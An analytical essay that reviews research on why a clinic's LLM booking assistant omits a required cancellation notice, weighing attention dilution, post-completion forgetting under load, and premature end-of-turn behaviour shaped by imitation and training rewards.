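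Chen and colleagues also tried split-softmax. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the conflicting prompts only from 0.56 to 0.57, and it lowered Phi-3's from 0.58 to 0.52. These results don't clearly contradict the earlier one, because the test prompts contained a single request rather than a long conversation, so there may have been little decay to repair. They do suggest that when a model fails to follow an instruction for reasons other than decay, increasing its attention to the instruction won't help much.

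### Adding tool descriptions to the context

Gamage's experiment is the closest to the clinic's situation because it varies the amount of tool text while keeping the conversation the same. In 4,416 trials, 12 models worked through a scripted investigation of a software fault. At turn 2, they read a file of eight rules about the form of their replies, including one to end every response with a fixed tag. Between turns 5 and 25, they had to write a long summary of the incident, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

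Gamage tested each model in at least two versions of the experiment, or arms. The model had three tools in the control arm, and the second arm added 20 cloud-management tools it didn't need. At turn 5, the context averaged 2,639 tokens in the control arm and 12,623 with the extra tools. For two of the models, Gamage added a third arm with 20 descriptions of monitoring tools. These had the same structure as the cloud tools' descriptions and were slightly longer, averaging 620 tokens each, but didn't mention cloud operations.

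Across 4,004 trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failure (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), but the number of turns did not (p = 0.78). This fits the idea that text competes for attention, since additional turns should then matter only through the text they add.

The position of the text also fits. OpenAI's interface puts the extra descriptions in the system message, where they would come before the rules. They would give the model more text to spread its attention over without moving the rules further from the reply.

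In the third arm, the longer monitoring descriptions accounted for 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If only length mattered, they should have done at least as much damage as the cloud descriptions. Gamage attributes the remaining 62% to 100% to the content of the cloud descriptions. This also weakens the result for token counts. Most of the large differences in length came from adding the cloud descriptions, so the regression may partly reflect their content.

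Dilution could account for this if descriptions related to the task score higher than filler and so take more attention. Two other findings are consistent with this. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that models did worse when they had to find an answer in dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same. Xiang found that in the deeper layers of trained models, a prompt faded faster when it was followed by coherent text than when it was followed by the same kind of text with its sentences shuffled. Perhaps coherent text gives the model something more relevant to attend to, but Xiang didn't test that. Neither study tested rules about replies, and Gamage couldn't measure attention because commercial interfaces don't reveal it.

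The effect of the extra cloud tools was also uneven. With Llama 3.3 70B, at least one rule failed in 23% of trials with the tools and 3% without them at turn 5. By turn 25, the figure was 47% with or without them. GPT-4.1 failed more often with the tools at turn 25 (33% against 3%) but less often at turn 20 (7% against 33%). Each percentage comes from about 30 trials, so some of the variation is probably chance.

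The closing tag is the most relevant of the eight rules to the clinic. Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models. Averaged over the six conversation lengths, the extra tools reduced compliance with the tag rule from 38% to 27% in Qwen 3.5, from 77% to 69% in Nemotron 120B and from 98% to 96% in Mistral Large 3. Gemma 4 31B always included the tag. The drops are in the direction dilution predicts, but with 180 trials per average, only Qwen's is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance. Over the course of the conversation, compliance with a prohibition fell more steeply than compliance with this rule or the other requirements.

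Another difference is that the clinic's rule is in the system prompt, while Gamage's models received their rules as a tool result when they read the file. Models may learn in training to treat text from the developer as more binding than the contents of a file. If so, the clinic's rule would be more robust than Gamage's.

### Length when the model can still find the text

A model might fail in a long context because it can't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text but doesn't use it properly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these causes. They inserted filler between the information and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, and separately asked the model to recite the original text word for word.

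With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than in a short context. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% across the five models in the study, even though the models could retrieve everything they needed.

In one example, the filler was 25,000 blank spaces. The model correctly repeated that x1 was 100 and that x2 equaled x1, and it calculated that x2 was 100. It then wrote that it couldn't solve the problem because it didn't have the value of x2.

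A similar gap could exist at the clinic. If an engineer asked the assistant what every booking reply must include, it might quote the rule correctly. That would show that it can find the rule in its context, but not that the rule influences its replies.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The information and the question then shared all the attention, as they do in a short context, but they were still far apart. Performance fell by a similar amount. Dilution by the filler therefore can't explain that loss. Something else about length, perhaps the distance between related pieces of text, must be responsible.

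The effect varied by model. With up to 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini improved on the mathematics problems. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the general-knowledge questions. These models are old now, and none of the tasks involved a standing rule about the reply.

A study of agents found that a shorter context can even do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models tasks of 2 to 32 dependent steps, such as tracking several account balances. With the full history, each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36%. When Mittal shortened the history without changing the number of steps in the tasks, each doubling reduced the odds by about 50%.

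Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the damage, not the length of the context. But shortening the context also removed some of the agent's earlier work, and that loss could easily outweigh any benefit from having less text. The study measured whether agents got the right answer, not whether they followed rules about how to present it. It still gives developers reason to doubt that deleting old messages will bring back a missing notice.

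### Omissions in short contexts

Gamage's results don't fit a growing context as the main cause, which would make broken rules rare in short contexts and more common in every model as the context fills up. In the control arm at turn 5, with about 2,600 tokens of context, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each broke at least one of the eight rules in every trial, so that failure rate could not rise further. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 185 trials, even with the extra tool descriptions and up to 25 turns of conversation. Gamage doesn't know why Gemma broke so few rules, and suggests that its training, its design or the way its host serves it could be responsible.

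The AGENTIF results suggest the same, since even the best model broke two rules in five without running any tools. Having to follow a dozen rules at once may itself be a problem.

The clinic's context is about as short as these, and its tool result is a few dozen tokens long. Dilution could explain the missing notice only if the model gives the booking record attention far out of proportion to its length, and no published measurement shows whether models do this with tool results. Dilution is a more plausible explanation for an assistant with 20 tools, or one whose tools return pages of text.

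## Explanation two: a step left for the end is forgotten under load

On this explanation, the main task crowds out a step that falls due only once the task is over. People who photocopy a document sometimes walk off with the copy and leave the original on the glass. They know they have to remove the original, but they already have what they came for. The clinic's assistant does something similar when it confirms the booking and leaves out the notice. This could happen even in a short context, where dilution is a weak explanation.

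### Slips after the main goal

Psychologists call the photocopier slip a post-completion error. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, give the example of someone who takes the cash from a cash machine but leaves the card. They attribute the error to a high load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. When the load is high, the person forgets the extra step as soon as they reach the main goal, but when it is low they usually remember, which would explain why people make the error only some of the time.

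One experiment tested this with a computer game about destroying enemy ships. Players had to switch on a tracking device before firing and switch it off after destroying the ship. Some also had to remember letters while they played. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reports that players with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember left the tracker on about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for low-capacity players who had to remember letters. These groups differed in both capacity and load, so the gap overstates the effect of load alone.

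Researchers later used the same game to test ways of preventing the error. A cue that appeared just before the last step eliminated it, but a static cue earlier in the task had no reliable effect. Praise, criticism and retraining worked no better than practice alone. The error also disappeared when the researchers redesigned the game so that players had to switch off the tracker before they could complete the task.

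Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a simulated doughnut machine. After each order, 31 participants had to click a button to clean the machine before turning to another computer for the next order. In some rounds, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted them. They forgot to clean the machine in 29.8% of rounds when the interruption came just before that step, in 8.9% when it came earlier and in 8.6% when there was none.

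The researchers explain this with a theory that each step of a routine brings the next one to mind. An interruption breaks that link, and by the cleaning step the machine looks finished and the next order is waiting. But interruptions also disrupted ordinary steps. People moved to the wrong stage of the process 22.6% of the time just after an interruption and 0.6% of the time without one. The main difference is that people often skipped the cleaning step even without an interruption.

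In a second experiment, 34 participants had to clean the machine only if the round began with a message about it, which happened in a third of rounds. They skipped the step in 27% of those rounds, compared with 16% of all rounds in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people. The clinic's rule is also conditional, like the cleaning step in the second experiment.

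### Remembering to act later

Post-completion errors are closely related to failures of prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes four processes: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating the action and carrying it out. A person can retain an intention and still fail to act at the right moment.

The model failed to start writing the notice when it was due. The clinic's rule was still in the context, so the model had not lost it, at least in the literal sense.

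The psychologists Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel distinguish two ways people recognise that moment. They can monitor their surroundings for a cue, or the cue can bring the intention to mind without any search, as when seeing a grocery store reminds someone to buy food. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* explains that monitoring takes more attention because the person has to keep the intention in mind. Spontaneous reminders also need some attention. In one pair of experiments, generating random numbers, a very demanding task, disrupted them, but a moderately demanding task did not.

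Forgetting also depends on the kind of cue. *Looking for cues over time* describes people who decide whether strings of letters are real words and also have to press a button when a certain cue appears. They process a whole-word cue anyway and tend to notice it, but they have to watch for a cue that is only a syllable. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a review of research on human memory, reports that heavy load is especially harmful when people have to watch for the cue.

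The review also describes the opposite error. In one study, people carried out an intention inappropriately 40% of the time without load and 74% under moderate load. If assistants behaved the same way, a demanding conversation might also lead them to add unneeded cancellation notices.

In this research, "load" can mean the difficulty of the main task or, as in Cantarella, Mastroberardino and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective memory*, the number of cues a person has to watch for. This section's explanation concerns the first kind, which an assistant faces when it has a hard booking to make rather than a long list of rules to follow.

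### Which predictions carry over to models

Unlike a person's memory, the model's context does not decay over time. The model would receive the same context whether the clinic's booking software took a second or an hour to respond. The model also doesn't have to hold the rule in a small temporary store, because the rule stays in its context. A person who makes a thousand bookings learns from them, but the model starts each one with the same internal settings unless its developer retrains it.

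Three predictions could still hold. Harder tasks should produce more omissions even when the amount of text stays the same. Assistants should omit an element more often when it is due at the end of a reply than when it is due at the beginning. A cue given just before the notice is due should help more than an earlier one.

The first prediction does little to explain the clinic case. Booking one appointment with one tool is easy, so the clinic's assistant should rarely forget anything if load is the main cause. The position of the notice is a more likely cause, since people sometimes skip a last step even when the task is easy.

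The cue is also different. A grocery store is there whether or not the passer-by remembers the shopping. After "Tuesday at 3.", nothing new appears in the context to mark the point where the model has to produce the first word of the notice instead of the end-of-turn flag. *PM-Bench* (2026), a test of prospective memory in agents, uses more visible cues. For example, the agent has to book an appointment when a slot opens in an online portal.

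### What happens when a prompt includes a second task

Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* tests the first two predictions. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of formatting instruction. Each prompt asks for a piece of writing and sets a rule for it, such as using only capital letters. Mittal added a second task after the first: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, some arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Three models received over 8,000 prompts in total, and programs checked the replies. The models had no tools, and each test consisted of one prompt and one reply.

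The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the formatting instruction.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
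| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Compliance fell in all 18 comparisons, by 1.1 to 19.5 points. The largest drop, for o4-mini with five arithmetic problems, is also one of the least certain (p = .070; 95% confidence interval for compliance, 53.7% to 79.6%). The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, whose compliance fell by 6 to 12 points with a single question or problem (p < .001 each time). Even these p-values may be too low, because the three runs reused the same 90 instructions.

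The results don't closely follow task difficulty. Mittal classed trivia as low load and arithmetic as high, yet o4-mini's compliance fell more with a trivia question than with one arithmetic problem. DeepSeek and Llama both did better with three problems than with one. Only o4-mini got steadily worse as the number of problems grew, and the cap of 2,048 tokens per reply may have contributed. That cap includes the reasoning o4-mini does before it answers, so some replies may have run out of tokens.

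Length doesn't explain the pattern either. The prompts with a news article averaged about 890 tokens, compared with about 140 for those with one arithmetic problem. Llama lost 2.1 points with the article and 7.0 with the arithmetic. Attention dilution was probably a small part of the added tasks' effect on compliance.

If the task and the instruction compete for a limited capacity, the instruction should also make the task harder. Mittal found that adding a formatting instruction lowered accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93.3% to 85.9% in o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% in DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% in Llama. Accuracy on trivia questions barely changed. Mittal also reports a drop from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, but that compares single arithmetic problems without the instruction to sets of three with it.

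The contrast between arithmetic and trivia is some of the study's better evidence for load. Scores on multiple-choice questions also fell, by 6 to 10 points, but the grading may have exaggerated the drop. If a reply didn't state its answer in the expected form, the grading program took the first capital letter from A to D, which could easily be the wrong one in a reply written entirely in capitals.

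### Instructions due at the end

Mittal concludes that load reduces compliance most for instructions about how to end a response. When one arithmetic problem was added, compliance with an instruction to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek and by 17 in each of the other models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and not at all in the others.

With only six prompts per type, each prompt accounts for nearly 17 points, so failures on three prompts would be enough to produce DeepSeek's 50-point drop on that instruction. Some of the other large drops were on instructions unrelated to endings. Llama's compliance with a rule to write the whole reply in JSON, a structured data format, also fell by 50 points, and DeepSeek's compliance with a rule about the number of bullet points fell by 44.

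The design also makes endings especially hard to get right. The prompt might include a request for a song that ends on a certain word, with nothing after it, and then a request for a news summary. A model that answers in order will write the word at the end of the song and then break the rule by starting the summary. Mittal classifies such failures as "terminal omission" even though the reply contains the required ending, whereas the clinic's assistant never wrote its notice.

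A closer test of position would compare similar elements at the beginning and end of a reply. In a separate experiment with several instructions per prompt, the models included a required title in 86% to 100% of replies and a required postscript in 78% to 100%. Only o4-mini did noticeably worse on the postscript than on the title. The gap is much smaller than the 50-point drop, though a title and a postscript may differ in difficulty for reasons other than position.

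The number of chances a model has to apply a rule doesn't determine which kind of rule will fail more often. Mittal suggests that prohibitions hold up well because the model can apply them at every word, while it has only one chance to apply an instruction about the ending. But the model can also break a prohibition at every word. If it had a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of 500 words, it would break the rule in 39% of replies. In Gamage's long conversations, the rule that lost compliance faster was a prohibition.

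### Testing the reminder

Mittal also tried a prompt that put the formatting instruction under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a sentence reminding the model to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. The average gain over the ordinary prompts was 17.7 points for o4-mini, 16.9 for DeepSeek and 12.7 for Llama. Mittal attributes the recovery to the reminder sentence.

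However, the new prompts also dropped the original writing task. A model that previously had to write an essay in capitals and solve an arithmetic problem now only had to solve the problem in capitals. With one arithmetic problem, the average reply shrank from 624 tokens to 317. The instruction was also easier to interpret because it could apply to only one task.

In all 18 comparisons, compliance with the new prompts was higher than when the models had the writing task without the added task. A reminder that cancelled the effect of the added task would have raised compliance only to that level. The new prompts were probably easier for reasons unrelated to the reminder.

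Mittal isolated the effect of the reminder sentence only in the experiment with several instructions, where it raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The reminder might help more when there is only one instruction to recall, but the study provides no evidence that it produces gains of 13 to 18 points.

A small effect would fit the human experiments, in which an early cue didn't help. The sentence comes at the end of the prompt, so the model may write hundreds of words before a closing line is due. In a tool-using assistant, a reminder could arrive with the tool result, after most of the work and just before the final response. Mittal's study can't show whether a reminder at that point works better.

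### Recalling a constraint without acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for the analogy. It tests whether models warn users about something mentioned earlier in a conversation. A user might mention that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talk about other things and then say, "I've arrived." The model should remind the user about the cello without being asked.

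The leading models correctly answered direct questions, such as where the cello was, about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. In the same conversations, they often failed to give the warning, and they failed more often as the conversations grew longer. In the terms of human prospective memory, they retained the information but didn't initiate the action.

To test the effect of load, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated request to the user's last message. GPT-4.1 then gave the warning in 36.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 98.2% to 91.6% with a high level of reasoning, and from 89.8% to 64.6% with none. Dilution is an unlikely cause, because the conversations averaged only 2,500 tokens and one more request adds little text.

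Another possibility is that the added request changed what counted as a finished reply, rather than using up capacity the model needed for the warning. "I've arrived" contains no request, so the warning is the obvious thing to write. Once the message includes a request, a reply that only answers it looks complete, even without the warning.

Another experiment, which combined the scenarios with competition mathematics problems, comes closer to isolating load. Among attempts with equally long reasoning, models gave the warning more often when they had solved the problem than when they had failed. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of spare reasoning capacity. Something other than length clearly mattered, but it may not have been spare capacity. Failed attempts may differ from successful ones in other ways, such as whether the model is still working on the problem when the warning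 is due.

No one had told the models to give these warnings, whereas the clinic's notice was required by an explicit rule, which should be easier to follow. A model can also score well on warnings by giving too many. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 responded correctly in only 43.9% of the cases where the danger had passed and no warning was needed.

### A workflow graph that never appeared

*FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from tool use. The models in the study had to solve problems by calling tools and also produce a workflow graph, a record of the steps that other software could run again. They built the graph with a separate set of tools. Like the clinic's notice, the graph came after the main work, but it was a substantial product rather than a line in the final response.

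Liu and colleagues report that in 133 of 200 failed cases, the model largely completed the work and then stopped without producing a graph, which they call "objective forgetting". But their appendix lists 190 failures, and the model did the work without producing a graph in only 57 of them (30%). The remaining failures number 133, so they may have counted the wrong group in the main text. If so, the omission accounts for less than a third of failures instead of two-thirds.

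They then tried two remedies on Qwen3-8B, a small model. By default, 4.3% of its workflows passed. Prompting it for the graph after it had finished without one raised the pass rate to 15.1%, a gain of 10.8 points. Splitting the job into two stages, with only graph-building tools in the second, raised it to 20.4%, which is 5.3 points above the prompted version and 16.1 above the default. The paper's text gives 10.8 points as the gain from separate stages over the default, but that is the gain from prompting.

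So asking for the missing graph produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. This is the expected result if the model forgot the step, but also if it treated the answer as the end of the job or never knew that it had to build a graph.

There is a serious possibility that the model was never asked for a graph. The default system prompt in the appendix doesn't mention one, and it instructs the model to call a function named "finish" once it has the answer. Unless the request appeared elsewhere in the context, such as in the tool descriptions or the user's message, the model followed its instructions when it stopped.

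Building the graph was also hard in itself, much harder than writing the clinic's notice. When the graph was a separate second stage, Qwen3-8B completed the work successfully in 115 cases but produced a correct graph in only 44 of them. It had nothing else to do in that stage, so forgetting can't explain the other 71 failures.

Larger models produced valid graphs more often. In the default setup, Qwen3-8B did so in 34.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for GPT-5 and 84.9% for GPT-4.1. Using separate stages raised GPT-5's rate to 94.3% but left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged at 85.8%.

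In another setup, the model had to plan all its steps before carrying them out. In 130 of its 155 failures, it made the opposite mistake and built the graph without doing the work. This doesn't fit the idea that the last step is the one at risk. The model seems to have failed because it had two jobs at once, and the arrangement of the prompt influenced which one it dropped.

Agents also miss final steps that are part of the main task. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), an agent that had to save a Word document as a PDF opened the export menu and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. The user still had no PDF, so this isn't a post-completion error. The clinic's notice might have been omitted even if it had been part of the main task.

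### Whether forgetting is a mechanism

A sceptic could object that "the model forgot" only restates that the notice is missing. Forgetting can explain the omission only if it refers to something researchers can measure separately. Byrne and Bovair could do this with people by measuring each player's memory capacity, controlling the load, and checking whether these predicted the error. Mittal ranked the added tasks by how difficult they seemed, but the ranking predicted compliance poorly.

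Mittal calls the behaviour a "functional analog" of human forgetting. The proposed cause is that, while the model works on a hard task, information about the task may dominate its internal vectors and leave the instruction with little influence on the next word. Mittal's experiments measured only the replies, so they did not test this hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking whether they can still detect the instruction in the vectors just before the end-of-turn flag, then strengthening its trace to see whether the missing text returns.

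Such a test might show that the trace is weak because the instruction receives too little attention, in which case forgetting would be the same problem as in explanation one. Or it might show that the trace is strong and the model ends its turn anyway. Then the model would not have forgotten the instruction in any useful sense, and the question would be why it stopped.

The analogy is still useful for designing experiments. The clinic could compare simple bookings with ones that require reconciling several calendars, keeping the amount of text the same. It could also move the cancellation notice to the beginning of the reply, much as the researchers moved the last step in the tracking game. If omissions rose with difficulty and fell when the notice came first, the assistant's behaviour would match predictions from the human research, whatever the mechanism inside the model.

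## Explanation three: the model treats the turn as finished

On this explanation, the model drops the rule because it ends its turn too early, not because the rule has faded or the task has crowded it out. It stops after "Done, you're booked for Tuesday at 3." because a short confirmation usually follows a successful tool result, either in its training data or earlier in the same conversation. The model generates the end of its turn itself, so it can learn to stop too early.

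### Empty replies after tool results

In the most extreme form of this behaviour, the model writes nothing. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens with the label "end_turn". This typically happens when Claude treats its turn as complete, particularly after a tool result.

One cause is text that the developer adds after the tool result. In Anthropic's interface, the harness returns tool results in a message with the user's role, and that message can also hold ordinary text. In Anthropic's example of the mistake, a user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678, the model calls a calculator, and the harness sends back the result, 6912, followed by the words "Here's the result". The message should contain only the result. If a harness adds text every time, user text follows every tool result in the history, and Claude ends its turn to follow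 the pattern.

The other cause is sending Claude's finished response back without adding anything. Claude has already treated the turn as complete and will do so again. Retrying with an empty response fails for the same reason, so Anthropic recommends adding a new user message such as "Please continue", but only as a last resort.

Anthropic doesn't say how often empty replies occur, and it hasn't published an experiment supporting this explanation. If the explanation is right, it complicates delivering a reminder with the tool result, because adding the reminder as user text would recreate the incorrect sequence.

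The clinic's harness sends only the booking record, so this pattern can't explain the missing notice. But the empty replies show that after a tool result, a model can be more likely to end its turn than to write any word, even while the user is waiting for an answer.

### How the end of the turn competes with the notice

At each step, the model scores every token it could write next, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The end-of-turn token is one of the candidates. After "Tuesday at 3.", it competes with "To", the first word of "To cancel, call us at least 24 hours ahead".

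Suppose the end-of-turn token has a probability of 60%, "To" has 30% and all other tokens share the remaining 10%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model will leave out the notice every time it reaches this point. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the notice will begin here in 30% of replies. The scores of the top two tokens differ by only ln(60/30), or 0.69, so a small change in the context could make "To" the most likely token, and software that always picks the most likely token would then start the notice every time.

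A rule can therefore strongly influence the model and still fail. Without the clinic's rule, the probability of "To" might have been 0.1%. The rule would then have made it 300 times as likely, but the reply would look the same as if the model had ignored the rule.

Ending the turn is also irreversible, whereas if the model adds "See you then!" instead, it can still write the notice afterwards. Suppose a longer reply has four places before the notice where it could naturally end, and the model stops at each with a probability of 15%. It will reach the notice in only 0.85^4, or 52%, of replies. The model can omit a required opening line this way only by ending its turn at the first token, which is rare. Like the forgetting account, this explanation therefore predicts that models will omit closing lines more often than opening ones.

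Direct evidence shows that training can distort the probability of these control tokens. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on 300 tool-use problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

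At first, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid tool calls and valid text. Later, fragments of tool-call markup appeared in its text replies. Eventually, most of its output was an opening tool-call marker followed immediately by an end-of-message marker. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could still use tools, because its performance held up better when they changed the prompt format.

Any developer would notice this breakdown, and a slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, had milder problems. The breakdown shows that the end marker can become more likely for reasons unrelated to whether the reply is complete, but it isn't evidence that deployed models have a subtler version of the same fault.

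### Imitating the transcript

Developers often put examples in a prompt because models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Earlier replies in a conversation can act as unintended examples. If a patient books a second appointment in the same conversation, the model may copy its first booking reply, whether or not that reply included the notice.

Tool calls are also messages from the model, and they normally contain no closing line. Leaving it out is correct at the clinic, where the rule covers only booking replies. But for an agent that must end every response with a tag, 20 tool calls without the tag look like 20 examples of ignoring the rule.

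In *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*, an engineer at the software company JetBrains describes asking a coding agent to summarise its conversation after about 100 messages of tool calls and results. The agent responded with another tool call. Even when the engineer removed all the tools from the request, the agent called one that was no longer available. Moving the summary instruction to the system prompt didn't help either. In one attempt, the model did write a summary, but as the contents of a file it was trying to save with a tool.

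The engineer then pasted the whole history into a single message, with each tool call and result inside plain text tags, and the model produced the summary. The information was the same, but the context no longer contained a long series of messages in which the model responded with tool calls. This account comes from one engineer debugging one agent and includes no count of how often each version failed.

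Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for imitation in the attention weights. They found that when a model writes, say, the tenth token of a reply, it attends unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. Its total attention to those replies grew as the conversation got longer, while its attention to the system prompt fell. If the earlier replies were one-sentence confirmations, a model finishing its first sentence might therefore attend to the place where they ended. This is conjecture, because Wan and colleagues didn't examine the ends of replies.

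One experiment tested whether a shorter history improves performance on eight tasks, such as mazes and online shopping. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 68.9 when the harness periodically deleted all but the latest round. GPT-4o-mini improved from 64.6 to 71.1. In the models whose attention could be measured, deleting the history also reduced position-matching attention by 7% and increased attention to the system prompt. The deletion reduces both imitation and dilution, so their effects are hard to separate here.

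Shortening the history was harmful in Mittal's long tasks, where each step depended on earlier ones, but it may help an agent in a maze by removing the record of its wrong turns.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports similar behaviour in conversations where the user supplies information gradually. The final answer usually resembled the model's previous response, even when that response was wrong.

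*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Gumaan gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, a transcript containing a failed tool call and measured how likely they were to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the transcript recorded its failure. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help.

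When Gumaan had the models always pick the most likely token, they repeated the failed call in 19% of cases on average. Nearly all of these repeats came from one family, SmolLM2. Its three models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% for the other three models. Within SmolLM2, the larger models repeated it less often. The finding may therefore be weak evidence about the much larger models that companies deploy.

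In most of this evidence, imitation leads agents to repeat actions, not to omit a line from a reply. JetBrains' agent had the opposite problem from the clinic's: it kept calling tools when it should have written text. Imitation could still explain both if the outcome depends on what the transcript mostly contains. A larger problem is that the clinic's patient made only one booking, so the agent had no earlier booking reply to imitate. Imitation can explain why omissions continue within a conversation, but something else has to cause the first one.

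### Whether compliance sustains itself

The same process could keep a model compliant. Gamage suggests that models keep following requirements in long conversations because each correct reply becomes an example for the next. Prohibitions don't benefit in this way. For example, a reply without bullet points doesn't visibly demonstrate a rule against them.

Three of Gamage's rules required fixed text: a header at the start of every response, an incident number and a closing tag. In the arm without extra tools, Qwen 3.5 included the header and the number in every reply that Gamage scored, but the tag in only 23% to 47%, depending on the length of the conversation. Gamage proposes that the tag gets no reinforcement because it leaves no visible trace, but the tag is as visible as the header whenever the model writes it. The model may have had fewer examples of the tag to copy because it wrote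 the tag less often, which would not explain why it omitted the tag in the first place.

Gamage also argues that self-reinforcement can't be the full explanation, because it would have made compliance high from turn 5, and some models complied less than that. But reinforcement should take time to build up. In the same arm, Nemotron 120B included the header in 57% of replies at turn 5 and in all of them at every later point tested. It included the incident number in 37% of replies at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25. Dilution would have lowered these rates, so the figures fit self-reinforcement better, although something else about the turn-5 conversations could have made compliance harder.

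The study can't settle the question because each model continued from its own earlier replies. Longer conversations contained both more text and more examples of the model obeying or breaking the rules, so their effects are mixed. Comparing the arms with and without extra tools doesn't fully solve this. Gamage says these arms had identical histories, but only the script was identical. If the extra tools caused a violation at turn 12, the model could have copied it at turn 16, and the later failure would look like a direct effect of the tools.

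Gamage proposes giving the model an artificial history of perfect replies and testing it on a late turn. If compliance improves, the model's own earlier violations were part of the problem. Researchers could also remove the tag from every earlier reply and see whether the model stops writing it.

Self-reinforcement doesn't explain every complaint. The assistant in the GPT-4o-mini forum thread began leaving out its search results only after a few turns, when imitating its early replies should have led it to keep including them.

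### Rules that oppose a model's defaults

A model also brings habits from training to a new conversation. To identify these habits, Huang and colleagues removed rules from their coding tasks and recorded what nine models did without those rules. They labelled a rule as opposing the default if at least five models behaved in a way that would have broken it. They could recover labels of this kind for 287 rules, and most of the other rules rely on earlier annotations.

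All 12 models in the main benchmark scored lower on rules that opposed defaults than on all rules together. The gap averaged 5.8 points, ranging from 3.6 for GLM-5.1 to 7.4 for Seed-2.0-Pro. These figures understate the contrast because the overall score includes the rules that opposed defaults, which produced just over half of the verdicts. On average, the models scored about 12 points lower on these rules than on the remaining ones.

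The pattern also appears where programs did all the scoring, so it doesn't depend on the benchmark's unreliable language-model judge. The average gap there was 13.1 points, or about 16 when compared with the remaining rules. The labeling is weaker, because only 44% of the verdicts on rules that oppose defaults use labels from the experiment. The others use earlier annotations or labels of unknown origin.

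Some gap is inevitable. Suppose a model acts on each rule 75% of the time and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. It will satisfy 75% of the rules that oppose its defaults and 100% of those that match them. In this example, the defaults determine what the model does when an instruction has no effect, but they don't cause any of the failures. The benchmark can't distinguish this from a habit strong enough to override an instruction.

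The clinic could use the same method by deleting its rule and making some test bookings. The assistant might still give the reference number in many replies, since the number is in the booking record and patients often need it, but it would almost never produce the exact cancellation sentence. If its default reply was a single sentence with neither element, an assistant that failed to act on the rule would send exactly the message the patient received. No known study has measured how models reply by default after a successful tool call, so the claim that they tend to give short confirmations is still an assumption.

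### What training rewards

This habit could come from training that rewards the booking but not the wording of the reply. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for tool-using agents. An attempt scores 1.0 if the agent completes the task, 0.1 if it completes part of it and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a negative score. The reward has no separate term for the form of the final response, so unless the task itself mentions the notice, a successful booking scores 1.0 whether or not the reply includes it.

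Leaving the notice out of the reward doesn't directly discourage the model from including it. The training method in that study, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If one successful attempt includes the notice and another doesn't, training reinforces both equally.

Compliance could still fall in two ways. Training might weaken the habit of following format rules as a side effect of other changes to the model. The rules might also make tasks slightly harder, so that attempts that follow them succeed less often and training gradually selects against compliance.

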